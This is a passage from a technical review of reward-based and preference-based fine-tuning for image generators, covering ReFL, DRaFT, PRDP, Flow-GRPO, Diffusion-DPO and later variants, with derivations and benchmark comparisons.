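1. Update the generator on captioned pictures with its ordinary training loss, so that it keeps its general abilities.
2. Take a prompt, start from noise and run between 30 and 39 of the 40 denoising steps without storing anything for backpropagation. The number is random.
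3. At the next step, predict the finished image directly from the current noisy one.
4. Score the prediction with ImageReward, turn the score into a loss and pass its gradient back through this one step.

Stopping early works because an image's quality can be measured before the last step. ImageReward's scores were low for predictions from the first 15 steps, regardless of the starting noise. After 30 steps, the scores mostly separated good images from bad ones.

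Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on users' own prompts from DiffusionDB. People then ranked images from the untuned generator, ReFL and several other methods that also used ImageReward. The table gives each method's win rate (%) against the untuned generator.

| Method | 466 real user prompts | 90 difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Training with bad images labelled as "weird" | 55.2 | 51.7 |
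| Training on the best of its own images, one round | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Training on the best of its own images, three rounds | 21.0 | 26.2 |

With the same scorer and starting generator, the win rate on user prompts ranged from 21% to 59% depending on the optimiser. Lee and colleagues had used reward-weighted training on templated prompts. Xu and colleagues think it failed here because its weights lie between 0 and 1, so the generator still copies bad images, only less strongly.

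ReFL's advantage is modest but unlikely to be chance, since the standard error on the 466 prompts is about 2.3 points if each prompt counts as one comparison. The result is also direct evidence against the common account, because in 2023 people compared images made from free-form prompts and preferred those from a generator tuned with ImageReward. Strictly speaking, though, ReFL is not reinforcement learning, because it uses the reward's gradient.

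Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, developed a similar method, DRaFT. It runs the sampler to the end, scores the finished image and passes the gradient back through the last K steps. Each step multiplies the gradient, so if every step enlarged it by 10%, it would be 2.6 times as large after ten steps and 117 times as large after fifty. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as K grew, and that K = 1 gave the best reward for the computing time.

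Training through only the last step still affects the whole image, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image twice, repeats the last denoising step each time and adds up the gradients. This made learning about twice as fast with roughly 10% more computation.

Xu and colleagues report that using only the last step (K = 1) made training very unstable, whereas Clark and colleagues found it slightly better than ReFL. One possible reason for the difference is that Clark and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, which limits how much the generator can change.

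DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO on the 45 animal prompts. Clark and colleagues also used it to tune generators on hundreds of thousands of prompts. A generator tuned on Pick-a-Pic's prompts also did well on HPSv2's test prompts. Tuning on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score as well, though less reliably. In their largest run, which combined three rewards, the tuned generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the untuned one did so less than half the time.

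Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to newer generators in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. They run the sampler once without storing gradients, save its intermediate results, and then recompute only a few chosen steps with gradients. Memory use depends on how many steps they recompute rather than how many the sampler takes, and the gradient passes through at most one link between steps. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two FLUX models, their three variants beat earlier gradient methods on most measures.

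All these methods need a reward with a usable gradient. A program that counts the dogs in a picture doesn't have one, because a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the count the same.

### Predicting the difference between two rewards

The method that Deng and colleagues proposed, PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction), needs only the reward itself. Its derivation starts from the formula for the best distribution p\*, applied to a whole denoising path x̄ = (x_T, …, x₀) instead of a finished image:

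$$p^*(\bar x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\bar x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_0,c)/\beta\big)$$

A program can compute a path's likelihood, unlike a finished image's, but the KL penalty then covers the whole path, as in DPOK. Now take two paths a and b for the same prompt, take logarithms and subtract. As in direct preference tuning, Z(c) cancels:

$$\log\frac{p^*(\bar x^a\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\bar x^a\mid c)}-\log\frac{p^*(\bar x^b\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\bar x^b\mid c)}=\frac{r^a-r^b}{\beta}$$

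Write Δ_θ for the left-hand side with the current generator p_θ in place of p\*. PRDP trains the generator to make the two sides equal:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_\theta(\bar x^a,\bar x^b)-(r^a-r^b)/\beta\big)^2\Big]$$

The loss is zero for every pair only when p_θ equals p\*. Direct preference tuning fits a rater's choice, while PRDP fits the difference between two reward-model scores.

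Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1 and β is 0.5, so the target is 2. At the start the generator equals the reference model, so Δ_θ is 0 and the loss is 4. Training then raises the probability of path a relative to path b until the ratio of the two has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

In the large runs, each round had four steps:

1. Save a copy of the current generator.
2. Use it to make eight images for each of 64 prompts, and score them.
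3. Compute the loss for all 28 pairs of images within each prompt.
4. Update the generator once, with a limit on how far the likelihood of each denoising step can move from the saved copy.

Without that limit, training was unstable even on 45 prompts.

PRDP looks very different from DDPO, but its first update is nearly the same. When Δ_θ is 0, adding up the gradient of the loss over all pairs among B images of one prompt gives

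$$-\frac{2B}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\bar x^i\mid c)$$

where r̄ is the average reward of those B images. Reducing the loss therefore makes an image more likely if it beats the average of its own group. DDPO does this with a stored average, and PRDP with a new one from eight fresh images. Both methods received 512 rewards per round in the large runs, but DDPO spread them over 512 prompts. Much of PRDP's advantage may come from generating several images per prompt, and the comparison leaves open how DDPO would do with the same arrangement.

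The two methods did about equally well on the 45 animal prompts. The average HPSv2 score rose from 0.286 to 0.340 with DDPO and to 0.347 with PRDP. The next table shows the runs on more than 100,000 prompts, with a separate generator for each reward. Only the prompts in the first row appeared in training.

| Test prompts | HPSv2: untuned | HPSv2: DDPO | HPSv2: PRDP | PickScore: untuned | PickScore: DDPO | PickScore: PRDP |
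|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 training prompts | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.318 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.242 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0.208 | 0.199 | 0.234 |
| Animation | 0.274 | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.245 |
| Concept art | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.318 | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.244 |
| Painting | 0.265 | 0.257 | 0.317 | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Photo | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.316 | 0.217 | 0.178 | 0.239 |

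DDPO scored below the untuned generator on all six sets with HPSv2 as the reward, and on four with PickScore. PRDP improved every score, and its HPSv2 gains on new prompts were 79% to 106% of its gain on the training prompts. Both methods used the same reward models, training prompts, starting generator (Stable Diffusion 1.4) and number of rewards, so the reward models can't have caused DDPO's failure. The scores don't measure how much people would like PRDP's images, since each scorer was also the training reward.

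Deng and colleagues also tested whether the training images have to come from the current generator. On the 45 prompts, they trained one version on new images in every round (on-policy) and another on 51,200 images that the untuned generator had made in advance (off-policy). Both versions used the same loss and the same numbers of rewards and updates. The on-policy version reached the off-policy version's final score after about 10 of 100 rounds and kept improving. A fixed collection can't show which mistakes the generator makes after it has changed. This also matters for direct preference tuning, which usually starts from a fixed collection of pairs.

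### Flow-GRPO

By 2025 most leading image generators used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with noise x₁ in the proportions (1 − t) and t, and the network learns the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from image to noise. The sampler starts from noise and follows the velocity backwards without adding randomness, so the starting noise determines the whole path. Reinforcement learning methods like DDPO therefore have no step-by-step probabilities to adjust and few alternatives to try.

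Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise to every step in a way that, in theory, leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged:

$$dx_t=\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here dw is fresh random noise and σ_t sets its strength. Substituting the definitions of x_t and v shows that x_t + (1 − t)v equals x₁, the noise in the current image. Since the sampler runs backwards, the extra term removes a little more of the old noise to compensate for the new noise. Each step is then a Gaussian with a known likelihood, as in DDPO.

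For every prompt, Flow-GRPO makes a group of G = 24 images and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update uses these values in the same clipped objective as DDPO, with a KL penalty that helps preserve image quality and variety. If 6 of the 24 images are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct image gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group's mean and standard deviation replace both DDPO's stored averages and the second network that DPOK used to predict rewards. This is why *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) calls GRPO "critic-free".

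The published code differs slightly from the formula. According to *CANDOR* (2026), it subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This is sensible because, with the formula as written, a group whose rewards differ by only 0.001 would cause as large an update as one whose rewards differ by 1, even if the smaller differences were just noise from the scorer.

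Making 24 images per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps in training and kept the usual 40 for the final generator. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but they were good enough to compare with one another. Training became more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three tasks:

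| Task | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | rules applied to an object detector's output | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Writing a given text in the image | share of characters correct | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Human preference | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

On GenEval, the tuned generator beat GPT-4o's score of 0.84. Training used 33,199 different prompts for GenEval and 20,000 for text, all from templates. These two results therefore show that the optimiser can handle many prompts, but not necessarily every kind.

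The preference task is closer to open vocabulary; one of its evaluation prompts asks for teddy bears next to a car in a spaceship workshop. Tuning the generator on PickScore also raised its average ImageReward score on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, from 0.87 to 1.28. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in PickScore alone, although the two scorers may share some biases.

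The gains on templated prompts carried over to new objects and partly to larger numbers of objects. Training on 60 kinds of object raised the generator's GenEval score on 20 other kinds from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on groups of two to four objects raised its accuracy for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. The generator improved most on what the reward had measured. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, its score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545, but its score for textures fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

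### What the generator gains from training

A higher score can mean that the generator has learned something new, or only that it now does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* separates the two by giving the untuned generator up to 32 attempts at each of 553 GenEval prompts that Flow-GRPO had not trained on, and counting a prompt as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

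For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the untuned generator solved 347 of 353 prompts this way. One image from the tuned generator was about as good as the best of 4 to 10 images from the untuned one. Training had mostly made the generator succeed more often on prompts it could already solve.

The results were different for prompts that specified the positions of two objects. The untuned generator was right in 16% of its images and produced at least one correct image for 69% of the prompts. The tuned generator was right in 94% of its images and produced at least one correct image for every prompt, including 31 that the untuned generator had never got right in 32 attempts. On those prompts, the untuned generator could often draw both objects, but when it did, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

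The model can't learn a feature from a group in which no image has it. If a reward is all-or-nothing and a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, 29% of groups of 24 images contain no success. The paper attributes the new ability to the model using the same weights for every prompt, so an update from a successful "a dog left of a chair" also helps with "a cup left of an umbrella". This is a reason to train on many related prompts.

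Using the GenEval judge to select the best of eight untuned images recovers only 41% of the gain on positions but 90% of the gain on the other five skills, without any training.

### Later versions of Flow-GRPO

Work in 2026 has mainly tried to make training more efficient and give it a more informative signal. Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round, including rare successes on hard prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the best ones. When a prompt with a stored image comes up again, the group consists of 23 new images and the stored one.

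The old image came from an earlier generator, so its update must be corrected by the ratio of its path's likelihood under the current generator to its likelihood under the earlier one. The last denoising steps have so little noise that this ratio becomes extreme, so Zhang and colleagues regenerate those steps. Training was unstable without either measure.

On average, OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final results in 34.2% as many training steps. Its best scores were only slightly higher, at 0.96 against 0.95 on GenEval and 23.64 against 23.32 on PickScore. This qualifies the lesson from PRDP's experiment, since old images can speed up training if they are few, fairly recent and properly weighted. Using more of them made the runs less stable.

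*AdaGRPO* (2026) takes the generator's current ability into account when choosing prompts and when comparing images. Existing methods pick prompts at random, even though the generator may already have mastered some and have no chance on others. They also compare each image only with its own group, which can't show whether the generator as a whole has improved. The paper reports steadier training when AdaGRPO is added to Flow-GRPO and two similar methods.

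The best methods now score 0.95 or higher on GenEval, so it can no longer separate them. On GenEval2, which leaves more room for improvement, *DeFlowCritic* (2026) reports that GRPO raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 19.1 to 25.8 and that of FLUX.1-dev from 21.4 to 28.5. The reward came from a critic that was trained with 5,000 reference images and judges the generator's compressed images without decoding them. The critic can be used with any generator that has the same compression, so one built for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also worked for Large.

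### What the reward still limits

The limit to small prompt vocabularies came from the early optimisers. ReFL, DRaFT and PRDP tuned generators on large sets of free-form prompts, using the same kinds of reward model that are commonly criticised. Errors in the reward model are a separate limit.

Subtracting a group's mean score from each image's score removes any error shared by the whole group. If a scorer overrates every image for prompts about castles, for example, the excess disappears. But if it overrates saturated images, the error remains, because some images in the group are more saturated than others. Most of the biases found in audits, such as those for detail or for a person's apparent race, also affect some images in a group more than others.

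In Clark and colleagues' largest DRaFT run, the tuned generator sometimes added rich detail even when the prompt asked for a simple style. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the average PickScore for concept art and paintings rose under DDPO, although they describe that run as a failure.

Rule-based rewards can also misjudge images. Given the prompt "a purple bear", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a purple toy in all 32 attempts. GenEval marked them all wrong because its detector has a separate category for teddy bears. After training using Flow-GRPO with its KL penalty, the model still drew toys. Without the penalty, it learned to draw what the detector recognised as a bear, but in a single pale style. When the researchers counted teddy bears as correct, all the sampled toys passed.

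## Tuning on preference pairs without a reward model

The methods in the last two sections all need a score for each new image while the generator trains. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only rated pairs and a frozen copy of the generator. It generates no images during training, so each update takes little compute. Most later direct methods for images are variations on Diffusion-DPO.

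### From a rater's choice to denoising errors

The derivation begins as in the opening section: solve the formula for the best distribution p\* for the reward, insert the result into the Bradley–Terry model, and the normaliser Z(c) cancels. Training then makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, state the resulting loss for language models, and it has the same form for images:

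$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big)\Big]$$

where xʷ is the preferred image, or winner, and xˡ the rejected one, or loser.

Language models can use this loss directly, but diffusion models can't because the likelihood of a finished image is intractable. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, Diffusion-DPO applies the argument to whole denoising paths instead. The reward is defined on a path, the KL penalty compares distributions over paths, and the normaliser cancels as before. The likelihood ratio of a path is a product of T Gaussian ratios, one per denoising step, each of which is easy to compute.

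But the data contain only finished images and not the paths that led to them. Averaging over all the paths that could have produced a given image would require a distribution that has no closed form. Diffusion-DPO uses the forward process instead: it adds random noise ε to the finished image, as in ordinary training, and checks how well the network predicts that noise. For a noisy version x_t of image x, the denoising error is

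$$e_\theta(x,t)=\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

The log-likelihood of a Gaussian step falls with the squared error of the prediction, so a difference in log-likelihoods becomes a difference in denoising errors. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, give the final loss, which most implementations use without a separate weight for each noise level:

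$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta T\big[\underbrace{e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w,t)-e_\theta(x^w,t)}_{\text{winner's improvement}}-\underbrace{\big(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l,t)-e_\theta(x^l,t)\big)}_{\text{loser's improvement}}\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The factor T appears because the program samples one noise level at random instead of summing over all T. The quantity inside σ is called the *margin*. One update takes four predictions because the trained network and the reference model each process both images.

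The derivation makes two approximations. It takes the noisy images from the forward process, although the generator's own paths may differ. It also moves the average over noise levels from inside log σ to outside. Because −log σ is convex, this move makes the loss at least as large as before. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which applies the same method to crystal structures, points out that this bounds the loss but not the margin. The margin of a single pair is therefore only a rough estimate of how strongly the generator favours the winner.

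### Two generators with the same loss

Suppose βT is 500 and the reference model has a denoising error of 0.100 on both images. The table shows the untuned generator and two possible results of tuning.

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.098 | 0.104 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Result B | 0.102 | 0.108 | 3 | 0.049 |

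In result A the winner's implicit reward is 500 × 0.002 = 1 and the loser's is −2. In result B they are −1 and −4. The gap is 3 in both cases, so the loss is the same. But by this estimate, the generator in result B has become less likely to make the winner.

This matters for image quality because probabilities sum to one. If both images become less likely, some other images must become more likely, and no rater has judged those, so they could be good or badly distorted. The same network generates new images, so if it has become worse at removing noise from a good picture, its own pictures will probably be worse too.

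The margin between the winner's and loser's denoising errors can easily grow while both errors rise. The loss pushes the winner's error down and the loser's error up with equal force, but the two images show the same subject and are denoised with the same network weights, so a change that spoils the denoising of one tends to spoil the other too. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that over 2,000 training steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the margin kept growing while both errors rose, and the sample images got worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where direct preference tuning tends to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero.

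A rejected image is often mostly fine. *DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on video generators, tested how a local flaw affects training on the rest of the image, using the image generator FLUX. It blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each image's compressed version. The more severe the blur, the stronger the training signal to increase the error in the untouched 93.75%. A generator can therefore get worse at drawing a sharp background because the face in front of it was blurred.

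Fu and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the push on the loser when it would harm the winner. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors, and λ the weight on the loser. A training step of size η changes the winner's error by about

$$-\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

If ‖g_w‖² is 4 and g_w · g_l is 5, the usual weight of 1 raises the winner's error by η, while any weight up to 0.8 does not. If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, the weight needs no limit. Computing both full gradients would take a lot of computation, so the method uses the gradients with respect to the network's output instead, which makes the guarantee approximate. *PrefPI* (2026), which tunes a diffusion model that produces trajectories instead of pictures, uses a simpler safeguard that caps the loser's contribution and penalises any further increase in the loser's error. Together with a change in how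 the method stores and pairs examples, this made training much more stable.

### What re-runs of Diffusion-DPO found

Kang and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 900,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, covering some 58,000 different prompts. They generated images for three sets of test prompts and counted how often each tuned generator's image scored higher than the original's. The table gives this win rate in per cent, averaged over PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor. PartiPrompts is a varied set of prompts from a different source than the training data.

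| Training | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPSv2's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4 | 64.9 | 70.5 |
| Ordinary training on the winners only | 76.8 | 72.3 | 77.7 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 74.2 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 78.8 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

Diffusion-DPO improved the scores on all three sets, so its gains carry over to free-form prompts. But continuing the generator's ordinary training on only the preferred image from each pair did better.

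The order is reversed for SDXL, a larger and newer generator. In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared released versions of both generators on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score was 0.074 without tuning, 0.250 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.642 with training on the winners. For SDXL, the scores were 0.744, 0.934 and 0.647. Training on the winners brought both generators to about the same score, perhaps because the winners themselves are roughly that good. A generator that copies them would then improve if it started below their level and get worse if it started above. Diffusion-DPO uses the winners only in comparison with the losers, so it can improve a generator that is already better than both.

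The starting point can also distort comparisons between methods. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) found that Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO scored higher when they began from a generator already trained on good images than when they began from plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. The paper attributes this to the better start.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes an early large-scale use of Diffusion-DPO. The developers tuned versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters for 4,000 and 2,000 steps respectively, training only small added matrices (LoRA). People then compared images from the tuned and untuned models on 128 PartiPrompts captions, with about three votes per prompt. The developers report that tuned images were generally more attractive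 and had better spelling. This is human evidence for the weaker claim that Diffusion-DPO improves images for free-form prompts, but it doesn't show whether a reward-based method would have done as well. The study was also small, with about 384 votes per comparison, so the standard error near an even split is about 2.6 percentage points, and more if votes on the same prompt tend to agree.

### D3PO and fresh human choices

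Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of image pairs, usually made by other generators. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced D3PO, which is on-policy because people judge images that the current generator has just made.

Because the generator has just made the images, the program knows the exact path to each one and doesn't need to approximate it with added noise. Training on a whole path at once would take over 100 gigabytes of memory, so D3PO treats each denoising step as a separate decision, as DDPO does. Its loss for step t is

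$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\Big)\Big]$$

This approach assumes that if people prefer the final image, every step towards it was also better than the matching step towards the other image. That is often false. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the better final image may have been worse at an earlier step. Diffusion-DPO has the same weakness.

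The theory behind D3PO is also less exact than it appears. Yang, Tao and colleagues omit the normaliser from their expression for the best policy at each step. This is harmless at the first step, because both images start from the same noise and the normaliser would cancel. At later steps the two noisy images differ, so their normalisers generally do too, and the loss no longer follows exactly from the Bradley–Terry model.

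In the first D3PO experiments, a program rather than people picked the winner of each pair by smaller file size, larger file size or higher LAION aesthetic score. D3PO used only these choices, while DDPO, DPOK and reward-weighted training used the actual scores. D3PO's results were still nearly as good, so knowing the winner was apparently enough for these simple goals.

In the other experiments people did the judging:

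- **Hands.** The only prompt was "1 hand". People marked deformed images among 1,000 new ones in each of five rounds, and the share of normal hands rose markedly.
- **Anime characters.** With a different generator, the share of deformed bodies fell sharply at first and then levelled off.
- **Safety.** The prompts were phrases such as "provocative art", which can produce both acceptable and explicit pictures. One person labelled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds and another checked the labels. The tuned generator then consistently produced safe images.
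- **Matching the prompt.** Sixteen people compared two images for each of 4,000 prompts per round, over ten rounds. In a final test on 300 prompts, raters favoured D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, those from reward-weighted training 18.7%, those from the untuned generator 14.7% and those from training on preferred images 11%.

The experiment with hands used a narrower range of prompts than any of Black and colleagues' DDPO experiments, which weakens the idea that narrow prompt ranges are typical of reward-based methods. Researchers have picked narrow tasks both with and without a reward model when they wanted a quick, clear test.

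The last experiment's ten rounds of 4,000 prompts require 40,000 human comparisons, and by the end the generator would no longer make most of the images compared. In PRDP's experiment, training on new images worked much better than training on old ones, but a reward model scored the images. Without one, people have to compare the images in every new batch.

### Training on fewer pairs

Many of the pairs in Pick-a-Pic show two images of about equal quality, so the recorded choice is close to a coin toss. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed a filter called FiFA to remove them. It ranks each pair by

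$$\big|r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\big|+\alpha\,q(c)+\gamma\log d(c)$$

Here r is the PickScore of an image, and q is a language model's rating of the prompt, which is zero for sexual or otherwise unsafe content. The term d is the distance from the prompt to its neighbours, which favours unusual prompts. FiFA keeps the top 5,000 of 850,000 pairs.

Tuning SDXL on those 5,000 pairs took 18 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 1,760 for the full data. Three annotators judged each of 400 prompts and preferred the FiFA version 54.8% of the time and the full-data version 37.0%. The filtered data contained only about 2,000 different prompts, compared with 59,000 in the full set, so a clear difference within each pair evidently matters more than the number of prompts.

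The training settings may explain part of the gain, since the FiFA run for Stable Diffusion 1.5 used a learning rate ten times as high and much smaller batches. Still, randomly selected pairs did worse than FiFA, and those with the smallest PickScore differences did worst. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found the same pattern with ImageReward, where training on the pairs with the largest score differences improved the results and training on those with the smallest made them worse.

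The filter makes the method depend on a reward model again. People still provide the labels, but PickScore determines which of them are used. Because the formula uses the absolute difference in scores, FiFA can keep a pair even when PickScore gives a much higher score to the image the rater rejected. It tends to drop pairs whose images get similar scores, including any in which people care about something that PickScore doesn't measure.

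### Letting reward models rank the images

In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) replaced human raters with five scoring models, including PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. They had four newer generators each make an image for every one of Pick-a-Pic's 58,000 prompts, and the scoring models then compared the images. Each image's score φ is the share of comparisons it won. Karthik and colleagues estimated the cost at about $200, compared with roughly $50,000 for collecting Pick-a-Pic.

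Their method, RankDPO, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to every pair in a ranking of four but gives the pairs different weights. For images i and j with ranks τ_i and τ_j, the weight is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\varphi_i}-2^{\varphi_j}\big|\cdot\Big|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\Big|$$

Suppose the four images won 100%, 67%, 33% and 0% of their comparisons. The pair of best and worst images then has a weight of 0.82, and the pair of second and third has a weight of 0.06, so a mistake about the best and worst images counts 13 times as much.

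The next table shows SDXL's results on DPG-Bench, a set of long, detailed prompts. For the first measure, a vision-language model answers questions about whether the image contains what the prompt describes. The second measure is an automatic rating of visual quality.

| Training | Prompt match | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| Diffusion-DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
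| Training on the winners only | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO, Pick-a-Pic's images and human choices | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Diffusion-DPO, labels from HPSv2.1 | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| Diffusion-DPO, labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new data, since ranking adds only 0.42 points to Diffusion-DPO's result with the same five scorers. This does not show that scorers give better labels than people, because the images differ too. A fair test would have people and scorers label the same pairs. One of the five scorers, VQAScore, also works much like the measure of prompt match, which could inflate the results. However, people comparing images for 450 of these prompts preferred RankDPO's version of SDXL to both the original and the Diffusion-DPO version.

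The row for random labels is puzzling because these labels contain no information about preference, yet tuning on them gave about half the improvement of tuning on Pick-a-Pic's human choices. The gain may be due to chance or to training on other generators' images, whatever their labels. Either way, a gain over the untuned generator doesn't prove that the generator has learned anyone's preferences, so studies of direct tuning would be more convincing with a random-label control.

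Training on the winners helped SDXL here, although it lowered its scores when the winners came from Pick-a-Pic. This fits the explanation that copying the winners helps only when they are better than the generator's own images. RankDPO also raised the GenEval score of the 2-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.70 to 0.74. According to Karthik and colleagues, that model had already been tuned directly on three million human preferences.

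### Ratings of single images and a moving reference model

Diffusion-KTO uses ratings of single images instead of pairs. A person marks each image as good or bad, as with a thumbs-up button. These ratings are easier to collect than comparisons. Training raises the implicit reward of good images and lowers that of bad ones. The loss function was inspired by a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and the method is named after the psychologists who developed it, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In Kang and colleagues' re-runs, Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO on all three sets of prompts but did not beat ordinary training on the winners.

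Kang and colleagues changed the reference model instead. A frozen reference keeps the generator close to where it started, and they found that Diffusion-DPO often changed the images only slightly. Their version copies the current generator into the reference model every 32, 64 or 128 training steps. Without a limit on these updates, the generator stopped making plausible pictures, so they stop updating the reference once it has moved a set distance from the original. On Pick-a-Pic's prompts, this change alone raised the average win rate from 69.4% to 76.8%. Also giving more weight to the noisiest diffusion steps, where the implicit reward is otherwise very small, raised it to 78.8%.

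Simpler ways to let the generator move further did not work. Reducing β from 5,000 to 1,000 had almost no effect, and raising the learning rate fivefold cut the win rate to 24.4%. D3PO also replaces its reference model after every round and has no such limit, but it runs for only five or ten rounds.

MaPO needs no reference model. *ColorFLUX* (2026) describes it as replacing the penalty for moving away from the reference with an amplification factor. In Karthik and colleagues' tests on DPG-Bench, MaPO raised SDXL's visual quality from 0.72 to 0.80 but left its prompt match almost unchanged, at 74.5 compared with 74.7. InPO keeps the reference model. It runs the sampler in reverse to estimate the noisy images that would lead to a rated picture, instead of adding random noise to the picture. In Xu, Li and colleagues' comparison, InPO's average ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.748,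 about three times Diffusion-DPO's 0.250. On SDXL the two were almost equal, at 0.955 and 0.934.

### Finding the part of the image that mattered

A rater may choose one picture of a robot over another because the "42" on its chest is legible. Diffusion-DPO spreads that choice evenly over the whole image and all noise levels. ToPO tries to direct it to the right place, using only the frozen reference model:

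1. Add the same noise to both images, at four noise levels, and compare the reference model's errors at each location. A large gap means that the images differ there in a way that the model responds to.
2. Use the model's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to regions of the image, to find the words whose regions contain most of the gap.
3. Give those regions and noise levels more weight in the Diffusion-DPO loss.

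In a blind study of SDXL, 16 people preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% of comparisons overall and in 65.3% when judging faithfulness to the prompt. Over three training runs with matched settings, SDXL's average ImageReward score was 0.098 higher with ToPO than with Diffusion-DPO, but its PickScore was slightly lower.

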